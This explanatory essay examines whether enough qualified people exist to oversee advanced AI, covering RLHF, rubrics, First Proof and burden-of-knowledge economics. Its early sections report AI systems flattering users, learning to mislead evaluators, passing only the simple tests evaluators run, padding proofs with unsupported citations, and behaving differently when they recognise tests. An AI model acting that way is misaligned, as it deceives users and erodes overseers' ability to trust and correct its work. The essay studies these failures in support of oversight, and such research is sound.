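# Rising expertise requirements and the supply of people able to oversee advanced AI

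## What human oversight of AI is and why qualified people might run short

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to notice and correct the failures of AI systems. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes it in similar terms for AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with software tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to build further AI, sets a stricter condition, that overseers must understand the process and exercise informed control over it. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that the Act poorly specifies how much they must understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for oversight, lists who is qualified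 to do it as an open question.

An evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's output to train the system, test it or approve its work for use. The evaluator pool for an output is the people who can judge it, are available to do so and are independent of the system's developer. That pool includes most literate adults when the output is a summary of an everyday anecdote, but only a small share of mathematicians when it is a proof in metric geometry.

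### Where human judgement enters

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company prepares a model for release. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, the company has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. Some ratings come directly from people, including ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

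Other ratings come from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader (often another AI model) uses to check an answer. The instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort the criteria into essential, important and optional points and pitfalls, and require each item to be complete enough that a non-expert doesn't have to look anything up. A rubric therefore shifts the need for expertise from grading to writing the criteria, and a doctor who writes one good rubric can have it applied thousands of times.

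Before release, OpenAI runs fixed test sets, safety evaluations and small trials with users. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length to catch what the automatic tests miss. After release, staff monitor usage and feedback. Once a system is doing real work, people who may have no connection with the developer also check what it produces, such as the programmer who approves AI-written code or the referee who reads an AI-written proof.

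### How a system learns from ratings, including wrong ones

The classic method of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version used at OpenAI. People see two outputs from a language model and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The reward model is needed because people cannot rate the enormous number of outputs that training requires.

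This procedure trains the model on a prediction of what raters would prefer, not on the truth, and that prediction can be wrong even when the raters are right. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against the reward model improved summaries, but heavier training made them worse in the raters' judgment, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Better reward models can help with this problem, but they cannot correct the raters' own mistakes, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce them.

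Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised form of RLHF, training reweights each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to its reward $r$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user asserts something false, and the untrained model is equally likely to agree or to correct them. Suppose also that raters like agreement enough to give the agreeing answer one extra point of reward. At $\beta = 1$ the chance of agreement rises from 50% to 73%, and at $\beta = 2$ to 88%. Shapira and colleagues proved that under light training sycophancy grows whenever agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections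 do. The training amplifies the bias, but the bias comes from the ratings. The effect fades where the untrained model gives nearly the same verdict every time, so it bites hardest on questions where the model is unsure.

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI concluded that this and the other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

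*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers look right, which is harder to spot than flattery. The researchers trained small models, now long out of date, and had people judge their outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the outputs were barely more often correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, in one version of the reading task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs.

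The way the model was rewarded explains the programming result. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were wrong elsewhere, because training does not protect what evaluators fail to check. This reward imitated the evaluators' habits and did not come from their actual ratings, so the programming half of the study is a simulation of RLHF in that respect.

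### From crowd workers to specialists

The first large RLHF projects were designed to require no rare knowledge from raters. Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. After training, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves, which suggests that trained freelancers could judge these summaries as well as the researchers could.

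Two years later OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company relied on about 40 contractors. It chose them partly for their skill at handling sensitive prompts and partly for their agreement with its researchers, so selection still depended more on care and judgement than on expert knowledge.

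Those arrangements are no longer used for the hardest tasks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports, and most practitioners would now agree, that crowd workers are good at labelling simple images or telling positive reviews from negative ones but cannot reliably judge whether medical advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. In the 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that future oversight might rely on more expert raters. By 2025, many specialists were doing this work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of medical conversation. That is roughly 185 criteria per physician. The same survey lists expert-written criteria for law and finance, and calls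 the cost of such work prohibitive.

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. Its second round came in June 2026. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten problems and obtained 39 attempted proofs. They recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and two or three of them graded each proof. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. For seven of the ten problems, the referees passed at least one proof with minor corrections or none.

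### Two shortages

Over six years, evaluators thus went from freelancers reading about someone's first date to specialists in stochastic differential equations. People who worry that evaluators will run out may mean a shortage of time to review AI work or a shortage of expertise to judge it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes both in its claim that human supervision struggles when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

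A knowledge shortage exists when too few people know enough to judge an output. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that even the best experts know only one narrow area, so nobody can judge work that draws on several. The First Proof referees faced a milder version of this problem. Many of the AI proofs explained routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hard ones, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A reader from another branch of mathematics could spend a month on such a proof and still be impressed by it. Finding the 30 referees took several rounds of invitations, which may mean that few people qualify, or only that few were free for a meeting in early June.

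A volume shortage exists when enough people have the necessary knowledge but there is too much for them to read. In the reading task of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes, whereas the correct answers came from groups of three to five human readers with no time limit. This task, at least, suggests that people lacked time rather than knowledge, although the experiment is usually cited as evidence that AI is exceeding human understanding.

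Software development has the same problem on a far larger scale. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code arriving with fewer human review comments per line. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though he presumably still could. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the volume of AI's work threatens to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

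That seems right for code, but mathematics is less clear because the two shortages compound there. Each First Proof system had at most 24 hours for all ten problems, and checking the results took 30 people several days. They managed it, so experts could still check research-level proofs in June 2026. But a surge in proofs strains the fields with the fewest referees first, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) warns that subtly wrong AI proofs may soon exceed what human reviewers can handle.

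The knowledge shortage may stay mild if far more people can judge an output than can produce it. Jan Leike, then a prominent alignment researcher, held in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that judging work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a buyer can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and a programmer can confirm a bug that someone else points out. But Leike also granted in a 2023 talk that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves. The first round of First Proof also counts somewhat against a mild shortage, since Abouzaid told Scientific American afterward that the team had learned how difficult it can be to check whether the results are correct. How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it probably depends on the subject and on how well the maker hides the flaw.

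### Scalable oversight and the size of the pool

Researchers' main response to both shortages is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well, or fast enough, unaided. Bodkin and colleagues compare two older definitions, each of which leans towards one shortage. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors used the term to mean using limited human oversight effectively in training, which concerns the amount of oversight available. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which concerns what the overseers know. Bodkin and colleagues add that no one has documented a leading AI company using such methods in production.

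*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, surveys the current state of oversight. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things overseers can check for signs of trouble: the computations inside a model, the reasoning text it writes while working out an answer, its actions, and messages between AI systems. The researchers judged that current techniques largely work on today's systems, but they identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Models already recognise some tests and behave differently in them. Future designs might also reason in internal states that no one can read, though the experts disagreed about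 whether such designs will become dominant.

The study mostly concerns these technical channels, not the supply of experts. Taylor, writing separately, calls the study's notion of oversight weaker than scalable oversight, but mentions tasks that are harder for humans to understand as part of the dominant problem. In practice, the technical channels depend on the supply of experts, because a legible chain of reasoning about metric geometry is useful only to someone who knows metric geometry.

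The pool of qualified evaluators may shrink, either in absolute numbers or only relative to the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes an oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen while the number of experts holds steady or grows, if AI output grows faster. It can also widen when capable people are present but ignored. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users in its trial liked it.

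An absolute decline in the number of qualified people would need a different cause. Experts might take jobs with AI developers and lose their independence. First Proof guarded against this by asking its problem authors not to work for AI companies for seven months. Or fewer people might reach the necessary level of expertise, which depends on how much a newcomer must learn before reaching the edge of a field. Economists call this the burden of knowledge and have measured it among inventors and scientists.

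## What research on inventors and scientists shows about growing expertise requirements

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out how inventors respond when each generation has more to learn than the last. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower area, which makes them more dependent on colleagues. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2005) gives the microprocessor as an example of this dependence. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. The project lagged because the next step needed skills that perhaps only Federico Faggin had.

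### How the model works

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch of it might be electronics, another biochemistry and another economics. The circle has a depth, $D$, which stands for how much there is to learn before reaching the frontier. Someone who wants to invent things chooses a starting point and learns a stretch of length $b$. This length is the person's breadth of expertise, meaning the share of the relevant knowledge that one person has mastered. The total amount learned is $b$ times $D$, and learning it costs

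$$E = (bD)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that sets how fast the cost climbs. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If it is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Once trained, the inventor has ideas at random intervals. Carrying out an idea takes a breadth of knowledge, $k$, which also lies between 0 and 1 and differs from one idea to the next. The inventor can work alone when $k$ is no larger than $b$, which is true of a proportion $F(b)$ of ideas. Otherwise, the inventor has to find people who know the adjoining stretches of the circle. In the model, all inventors of one generation choose the same breadth and never recruit more people than an idea needs, so the team size is $k/b$ rounded up to a whole number.

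Suppose $k$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each inventor has mastered half the circle, so that $b = 0.5$. Half of all ideas then need one person and half need two, and the average team has 1.5 members. Now let $D$ double while inventors put the same effort into learning. The same amount of knowledge covers only a quarter of the circle, so $b = 0.25$. Ideas are then equally likely to need one, two, three or four people. The chance of working alone falls from 50% to 25%, and the average team grows from 1.5 people to 2.5.

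In the full model, however, effort changes over time. Each person chooses at the start of life between inventing and an ordinary job, and enough people choose each that the two pay equally well. Jones proves that inventors then spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education. As economic growth raises incomes, each generation buys more education than the last, whether or not knowledge is getting deeper.

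The extra education can offset the extra depth. If $D$ and spending on education both double and $\varepsilon$ is 1, inventors still master half the circle and teams stay the same size. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, doubling spending adds only about 41% more knowledge, so breadth falls to about 0.35 and the average team grows to about 1.9 people.

Experts therefore become narrower only if depth outruns education. Jones writes depth as $D = X^{\delta}$, where $X$ is the productivity of the economy, and finds that breadth changes at the rate

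$$g_b = -\left(\delta - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of productivity. Breadth shrinks when $\delta$ is greater than $1/\varepsilon$. With the purely illustrative values $\delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 2$ and productivity growth of 2% a year, breadth would shrink by 1% a year and halve in about 70 years. Narrower people are also less productive in the model, because they have fewer facts and methods to combine. Jones makes an inventor's output proportional to $b^{\beta}$, so if $\beta$ were 0.5, halving a person's breadth would cost 29% of their output.

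The model predicts that people in deep fields will study for about as long as people in shallow ones. Inventors can choose their field, and they avoid fields that require too much learning for the likely reward. The people who do enter deep fields face less competition, which brings their incomes level with everyone else's. Because incomes are equal across fields, people choose the same amount of education in each, but in a deep field that education covers a smaller share of what there is to know. People in deep fields should therefore be more specialized and work in larger teams, but start inventing at about the same age.

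Jones also assumes that inventors can always find teammates at no cost. In the model, inventors spread out evenly around the circle to avoid duplicating each other's work, so someone always has the knowledge another inventor lacks. The model can explain why experts become narrow, but its assumptions rule out a shortage of them.

*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) summarises Jones's later work on skill shortages in poor countries. Jones described a "knowledge trap", in which specialists are of little use because nobody has the complementary skills, so fewer people train as specialists and the skills become scarcer still.

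### Six predictions and two million patents

The model yields six predictions, three about change over time and three about differences between fields. Jones tested them mainly on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Prediction | What Jones found |
|---|---|
| Education rises over time | Age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade |
| Specialisation rises over time, if $\delta > 1/\varepsilon$ | Specialisation rose by about 6% a decade |
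| Teams grow over time, if $\delta > 1/\varepsilon$ | US teams grew by about 17% a decade |
| People specialise more in deeper fields | Solo inventors changed field less often if their last patent built on more earlier ones |
| Teams are larger in deeper fields | Patents that built on more earlier patents had more inventors |
| Education is the same in every field | First patents came at an average age of about 29 in 30 of 36 fields |

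The growth of teams is the best supported of these results, because patents list their inventors and Jones only had to count names. Across all patents, including those from abroad, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period. It rose in all 36 technological categories and for every type of owner, from companies to governments.

Specialisation is harder to observe. Jones measured it by the chance that an inventor's next patent is in a different technological category from the last, reasoning that specialists find it harder to switch. He looked only at people working alone, because one cannot tell from a team's patent which member knew what. He also kept only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other, which limits the result to fairly prolific inventors. Switching declined in 34 of the 36 categories, but the decline was statistically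 significant in only 20.

Patents do not give dates of birth, so Jones wrote a program that looked up 224,152 inventors by name and postcode on a public website, AnyBirthday.com. It found a unique match for 56,281 of them, or about 7.5% of US inventors. The sample is not random. A patent lists the inventor's postcode only if the inventor has not yet signed over the rights, usually to an employer, so the sample favours people who had worked independently at least once. The age trend persisted when Jones controlled for this and for team size.

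Jones is too confident in his finding that inventors in every field start at the same age. To make sure a patent was someone's first, he counted only people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35. Any large group within that range will have an average age near 30, however much training their field requires. Jones reports that other age ranges give the same result, but any narrow range has the same problem. The range also limits how far the average can rise over time, so the true starting age could be rising by more than 0.6 years a decade.

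Jones measured depth by the size of a patent's citation tree, which includes the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back to 1975. Among patents with the largest trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size was associated with about one extra inventor. Drug patents had an average of 2.90 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. A large tree may also mean that a field has been active recently, which would give people a different reason to stay in it. Jones therefore puts less weight on the link between depth and specialisation.

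The final version, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones 2009), appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*. It keeps all six findings but reverses the order of the argument, presenting the facts first and then the model that explains them. Its abstract gives the direction of each trend but not the rate. It also reports "little variation" between fields in age at first invention, a slightly weaker claim than the working paper's "no variation".

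### Later starts and ageing populations

Ordinary patents might not reflect what happens at the top of a field. A companion study, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010), found that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors made their great contributions about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. The increase is about eight years after controlling for field and nationality, according to *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that first circulated the study. Einstein did his prize-winning work at 26, but only 7% of the great achievements came from people that age or younger.

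Population ageing may account for part of the six years, because having more older scientists and fewer young ones raises the average age of discovery even when nobody needs more training. But ageing doesn't change how likely any one 28-year-old scientist is to make a great discovery. In the working-paper version of *Age and Great Invention*, Jones used this difference to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of an older workforce from changes in productivity at each age. He found that great minds had become much less productive when young and had not made up for it after middle age, a pattern that ageing does not explain. The early decline was closely related to the age at which people received their PhDs.

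The patent trend is more vulnerable to the objection. During the years Jones studied, the large American generation born in the late 1950s moved from the young end of the 25-to-35 range to the old end, which alone could raise the average age of first-time inventors. But Jones found similar trends in narrower ranges, such as 25 to 30, where this effect would be smaller.

A later PhD also doesn't necessarily mean there was more to learn. Universities might keep students longer because they are useful in the laboratory or because jobs are scarce, and grant committees might favour older applicants. This objection has some force for Nobel Prize winners, most of whom worked in universities, but much less for the inventors in the patent data. Many of the inventors whose ages Jones found had not worked under an employer's contract, and their starting age also rose over time.

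### Why teams have grown

Teams have grown in almost every academic field, not only among inventors. According to a count of publications cited by Agrawal and colleagues, average team size rose during the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. In mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. Team papers also attracted more citations than solo papers, and this advantage grew over time.

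The burden of knowledge is only one possible reason research teams have grown. Cheaper travel and communication make it easier to work with people elsewhere. Scientists have to share particle accelerators and other expensive equipment. Laboratories may now list people as authors whom they would once have thanked in a footnote, and academics under pressure to publish can spread their risk by joining more projects. Expensive equipment cannot explain much of the growth in mathematics or the social sciences, but the other reasons could apply there.

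The reason scientists work in large teams affects who can judge their research. If physicists do so because accelerators are expensive, a single physicist may still be able to judge their proposal, since that doesn't require an accelerator. But if no one physicist knows enough to do the work, a single reviewer may not know enough to judge it either. Jones has suggested for this reason that funding agencies should have teams evaluate grant applications.

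### The release of Soviet mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues used the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate the burden of knowledge from the other causes, because it suddenly added knowledge to some fields and not to others. With few exceptions, Soviet mathematicians had needed case-by-case government approval to travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals, and few researchers elsewhere could read Russian. The restrictions ended around 1990, and decades of Soviet results became available to the rest of the world within a few years.

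Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, described the effect to the *New York Times* in May 1990. He had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organised sets become disorganised. "I had asked everyone in America who had any chance of knowing", he said. Then a colleague named Reshetikhin told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Soviet mathematicians were much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds and commutative rings). Their main sample contained 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They left out every paper with a Soviet author, so that new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians could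 not inflate the result.

In the subfields where the Soviets were strong, the average team grew from 1.34 authors before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards, or 33%. In the subfields where they were weak, it grew from 1.26 to 1.55, or 23%. Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives about 1.08, so teams grew about 8% more in the subfields that received more new knowledge. A regression that controlled for lasting differences between subfields and for yearly changes common to all of them also gave 8%.

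This is better evidence than a trend because it has a comparison group. Jones's trends ran alongside other changes over the same decades, including email, cheap flights and new rules for promotion. Those changes reached all mathematicians at about the same time and should have enlarged teams in both groups of subfields, so comparing the growth of the two groups removes their effect. The gap in team size between the groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, and any rival explanation has to account for why teams grew faster in the Soviet specialities only after that.

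Agrawal and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps that the theory predicts. In 1,012 papers from around 1990, references to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 per paper more in the Soviet specialities than in the other subfields. Authors in the Soviet specialities also became more specialised. The number of topics they had published on over the previous five years fell by 7% relative to authors elsewhere, and by 6% among people in their first five years of publishing.

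The most serious rival explanation is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1990, and they worked in the same specialities as the newly released research. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs became less productive and were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions and to stop publishing. People under such pressure might well team up to spread their risk.

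To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals based in Japan, which received Soviet mathematical research but few Soviet mathematicians. Teams there grew by about 7% more in the Soviet specialities. The check is useful but not decisive, because foreigners can publish in Japanese journals and the market for mathematicians is partly global. Agrawal and colleagues accept that competition may have played some part.

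The gap in team size also opened slowly, becoming statistically significant only after about eight years. This delay leaves more room for other causes, but it is roughly what Jones's model would predict. In the model, people choose their breadth once, before their careers begin, so most of the adjustment happens as new people enter the field. Consistent with this, when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, those in the Soviet specialities narrowed by only about 1% relative to others.

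The study also has statistical weaknesses. Its main comparison rests on six subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues used the full ranking of all 33, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant, although it was significant in the Japanese journals.

Agrawal and colleagues estimate that new knowledge accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet specialities, dividing the 8% by the total growth of 33%. This is too low if knowledge also contributed to the growth in the other subfields, because the estimate counts none of that growth. The estimate also depends on people responding to a sudden influx of knowledge as they would to a steady accumulation, but a sudden influx may be harder to absorb alone. The share could be smaller outside mathematics, because expensive equipment matters more there. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific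 Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), again describes the results as consistent with the burden of knowledge.

The growing burden of knowledge seems to make teams larger, but most of the growth in team size may have other causes. Team size is therefore a poor guide to how much expertise the work requires.

### The cost of changing field

Narrow expertise would matter less if experts could change field easily, because a field short of experts could recruit some from neighbouring fields. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hill and co-authors reported that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new research had. They call this the pivot penalty. An anonymous referee reviewed the study under an earlier title in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The referee praised the data but suggested other explanations,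 such as the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences, and thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of changing field.

Established researchers who change field also leave behind their reputation and contacts, so their difficulties don't show how much of the setback comes from having to learn a new field. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying PhD applicants, who had little reputation to lose. They analysed all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. About 38.5% of applicants wanted to enter a different field from their previous degree. Xiang and colleagues measured how far apart the two fields were by comparing the wording of their research abstracts.

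Applicants changing field had slightly lower grades. After controlling for grades, test scores and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. A referee from the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty for changing field, although this was not statistically significant on their main measure.

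The penalty at admission is small, and it may reflect the committee's doubts more than any real lack of knowledge. Outcomes after admission are better evidence about learning. At any given time, students who had changed field were about 11% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had not, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. But they published as much as the others and received as many citations. They apparently caught up but needed extra time, as one would expect if they had more to learn. They were also a selected group, because the university had rejected the applicants it considered least ready.

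### Whether the burden must keep growing

Some discoveries reduce what newcomers have to learn by replacing or simplifying older knowledge. Astronomers, for example, no longer need to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which Copernicus and Kepler made obsolete. In the model, this corresponds to a negative $\delta$, so depth falls as productivity rises. Jones connects this possibility to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that science advances through revolutions, in which one framework replaces another, and describes such a revolution as a possible escape from the burden of knowledge.

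Jones argues that no such escape happened during the period he studied. If inventors learn more in total but each covers a smaller part of the circle, the circle must have become deeper. If it had become shallower, better-educated inventors would have covered more of it.

This inference assumes that the extra years of education teach people more. If training has only become slower, people could start later and know less without any change in the depth of knowledge. The patent data do not rule this out, but the Soviet study makes it less likely to be the full explanation, because in that case the knowledge itself changed and specialisation followed.

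What happened between 1975 and 1999 doesn't prove what will happen next, so the objection may still hold for the future. But simplification is probably harder than the example of Ptolemy suggests. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because Newton's is simpler and works well enough for most purposes. Many new theories are added to the syllabus without replacing anything. Even when a new theory replaces an old one, the researchers who make the change usually have to know both.

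Tools also reduce how much people need to learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, and a programmer can ignore the physics of the chip. The length of the world's textbooks therefore overstates how much any one person needs to know. In the model, a good tool reduces $k$, the breadth of knowledge an idea requires.

In an appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones considers a related case in which narrowly trained people also have narrower ideas. He shows, for a simple version of the model, that teams still grow as long as the breadth of people's ideas shrinks more slowly than the breadth of their expertise. Teams did grow, so tools and narrower ideas do not seem to have fully offset the need for larger teams that specialisation creates, at least if knowledge was a main reason for the growth.

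Better teaching would also help. Jones points out that the depth of knowledge matters only relative to how fast one generation can pass it to the next, and that teachers' pay and course design affect that speed. He suspects that biology limits how fast people can learn.

A rival explanation for the decline in research productivity is that people have already found the easy ideas. Jones notes that US patents per research worker fell by about half after 1975, and he considers the growth of teams roughly large enough to explain the drop, but it seems too small. At 17% a decade, US teams would have grown by about 45% over the period, which would reduce patents per inventor by only about 30%. Some of the decline probably has another cause, and a shortage of easy ideas is a reasonable candidate.

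But a shortage of easy ideas would not by itself make inventors start later or specialise more. The evidence that people need more training is therefore stronger than the evidence that this need explains the slowdown in research. All of this evidence concerns people who make discoveries, and someone who only has to judge a discovery may not need to know as much.

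## Deciding how much expertise a judgement needs

Whoever staffs the oversight of an AI system must decide how much each evaluator needs to know. Judging work may take more or less knowledge than producing it, so the share of outputs one person can judge alone may differ considerably from Jones's $F(b)$, the share of ideas one inventor can carry out alone.

### When judging is easier than producing, and when it is harder

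Some answers are hard to find but easy for anyone to check. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but confirming that 83 and 97 are the answer takes one multiplication, no matter who or what found them.

Other answers need an evaluator with training in the field. If an AI system recommends a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, a layperson cannot tell whether the patient's body will clear the drug fast enough. A pharmacist can. Checking the dose takes the pharmacist less time than choosing it would, but it requires much the same knowledge.

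Finding a flaw can also take more knowledge than producing the flawed work did. A beginner can write a program that compares a password with the correct one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The program accepts the right password and rejects all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker who times the replies can work out the password one character at a time. A programmer who has never heard of timing attacks could understand every line of this program and still approve it.

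Leike's view that judging is generally easier than producing still holds in this example if "producing" means producing good work, since writing a secure password check takes the same knowledge as spotting an insecure one. But bad work that looks good is not easier to judge than to produce, and this is the work an evaluator most needs to catch.

A single output often calls for several of these judgements. Anyone can see whether a program runs, an ordinary programmer can see whether it is clumsy, and it may take a security specialist to see whether it is safe. Any of these people might find the one flaw needed to reject the program, but approving it requires ruling out flaws in every part, and so takes as much expertise as the hardest part to judge.

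### What grant reviewers gain from being close to the topic

Economists have used records of scientists judging each other's proposals to study whether knowing more about a topic makes someone a better judge of it. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, committees of scientists score applications. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines how these committees treated applicants whose work was close to their members' own.

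Reviewers who favour their own topic will raise the score of every proposal close to it, good or bad, while reviewers who understand the topic better will raise the scores of good proposals and lower those of poor ones. To separate these two effects, Li linked nearly 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Li then compared applicants close to permanent committee members with applicants close to temporary members, who have less influence. Li measured quality by later publications and citations.

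Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Li specifies in an earlier draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), that the bias favoured those projects. The extra information helped funding decisions at least as much as the bias harmed them, so allowing only impartial reviewers could make those decisions worse. Bias may also do damage that this comparison leaves out. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research.

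In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) organised a real grant competition at a leading research university as an experiment, assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, giving 2,130 scores. Random assignment matters because in ordinary peer review an administrator picks the reviewers and may send the strangest proposals to particular people.

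In this experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, the opposite of the favouritism at the NIH. One likely reason is that they did not know whose proposals they were reading, so they could not favour colleagues. Boudreau and colleagues found that neither self-interest nor random error fitted the pattern, and thought it more consistent with limits on how people process new ideas. Specialists may, for instance, notice more problems in a proposal because they know where such projects go wrong.

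Reviewers also marked down highly novel proposals. An earlier version of the study by Boudreau and colleagues attributes this mostly to what reviewers knew rather than to strategy, and finds that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty. Experts hired to judge AI systems may likewise reject a correct answer reached by an unfamiliar route.

Li's study is the better guide to whether expertise improves judgement, because it compared scores with later citations, whereas the experiment compared scores only with other scores. If specialists give harsher scores, they could be more accurate or just stricter. But citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, partly because a grant itself helps a scientist to publish.

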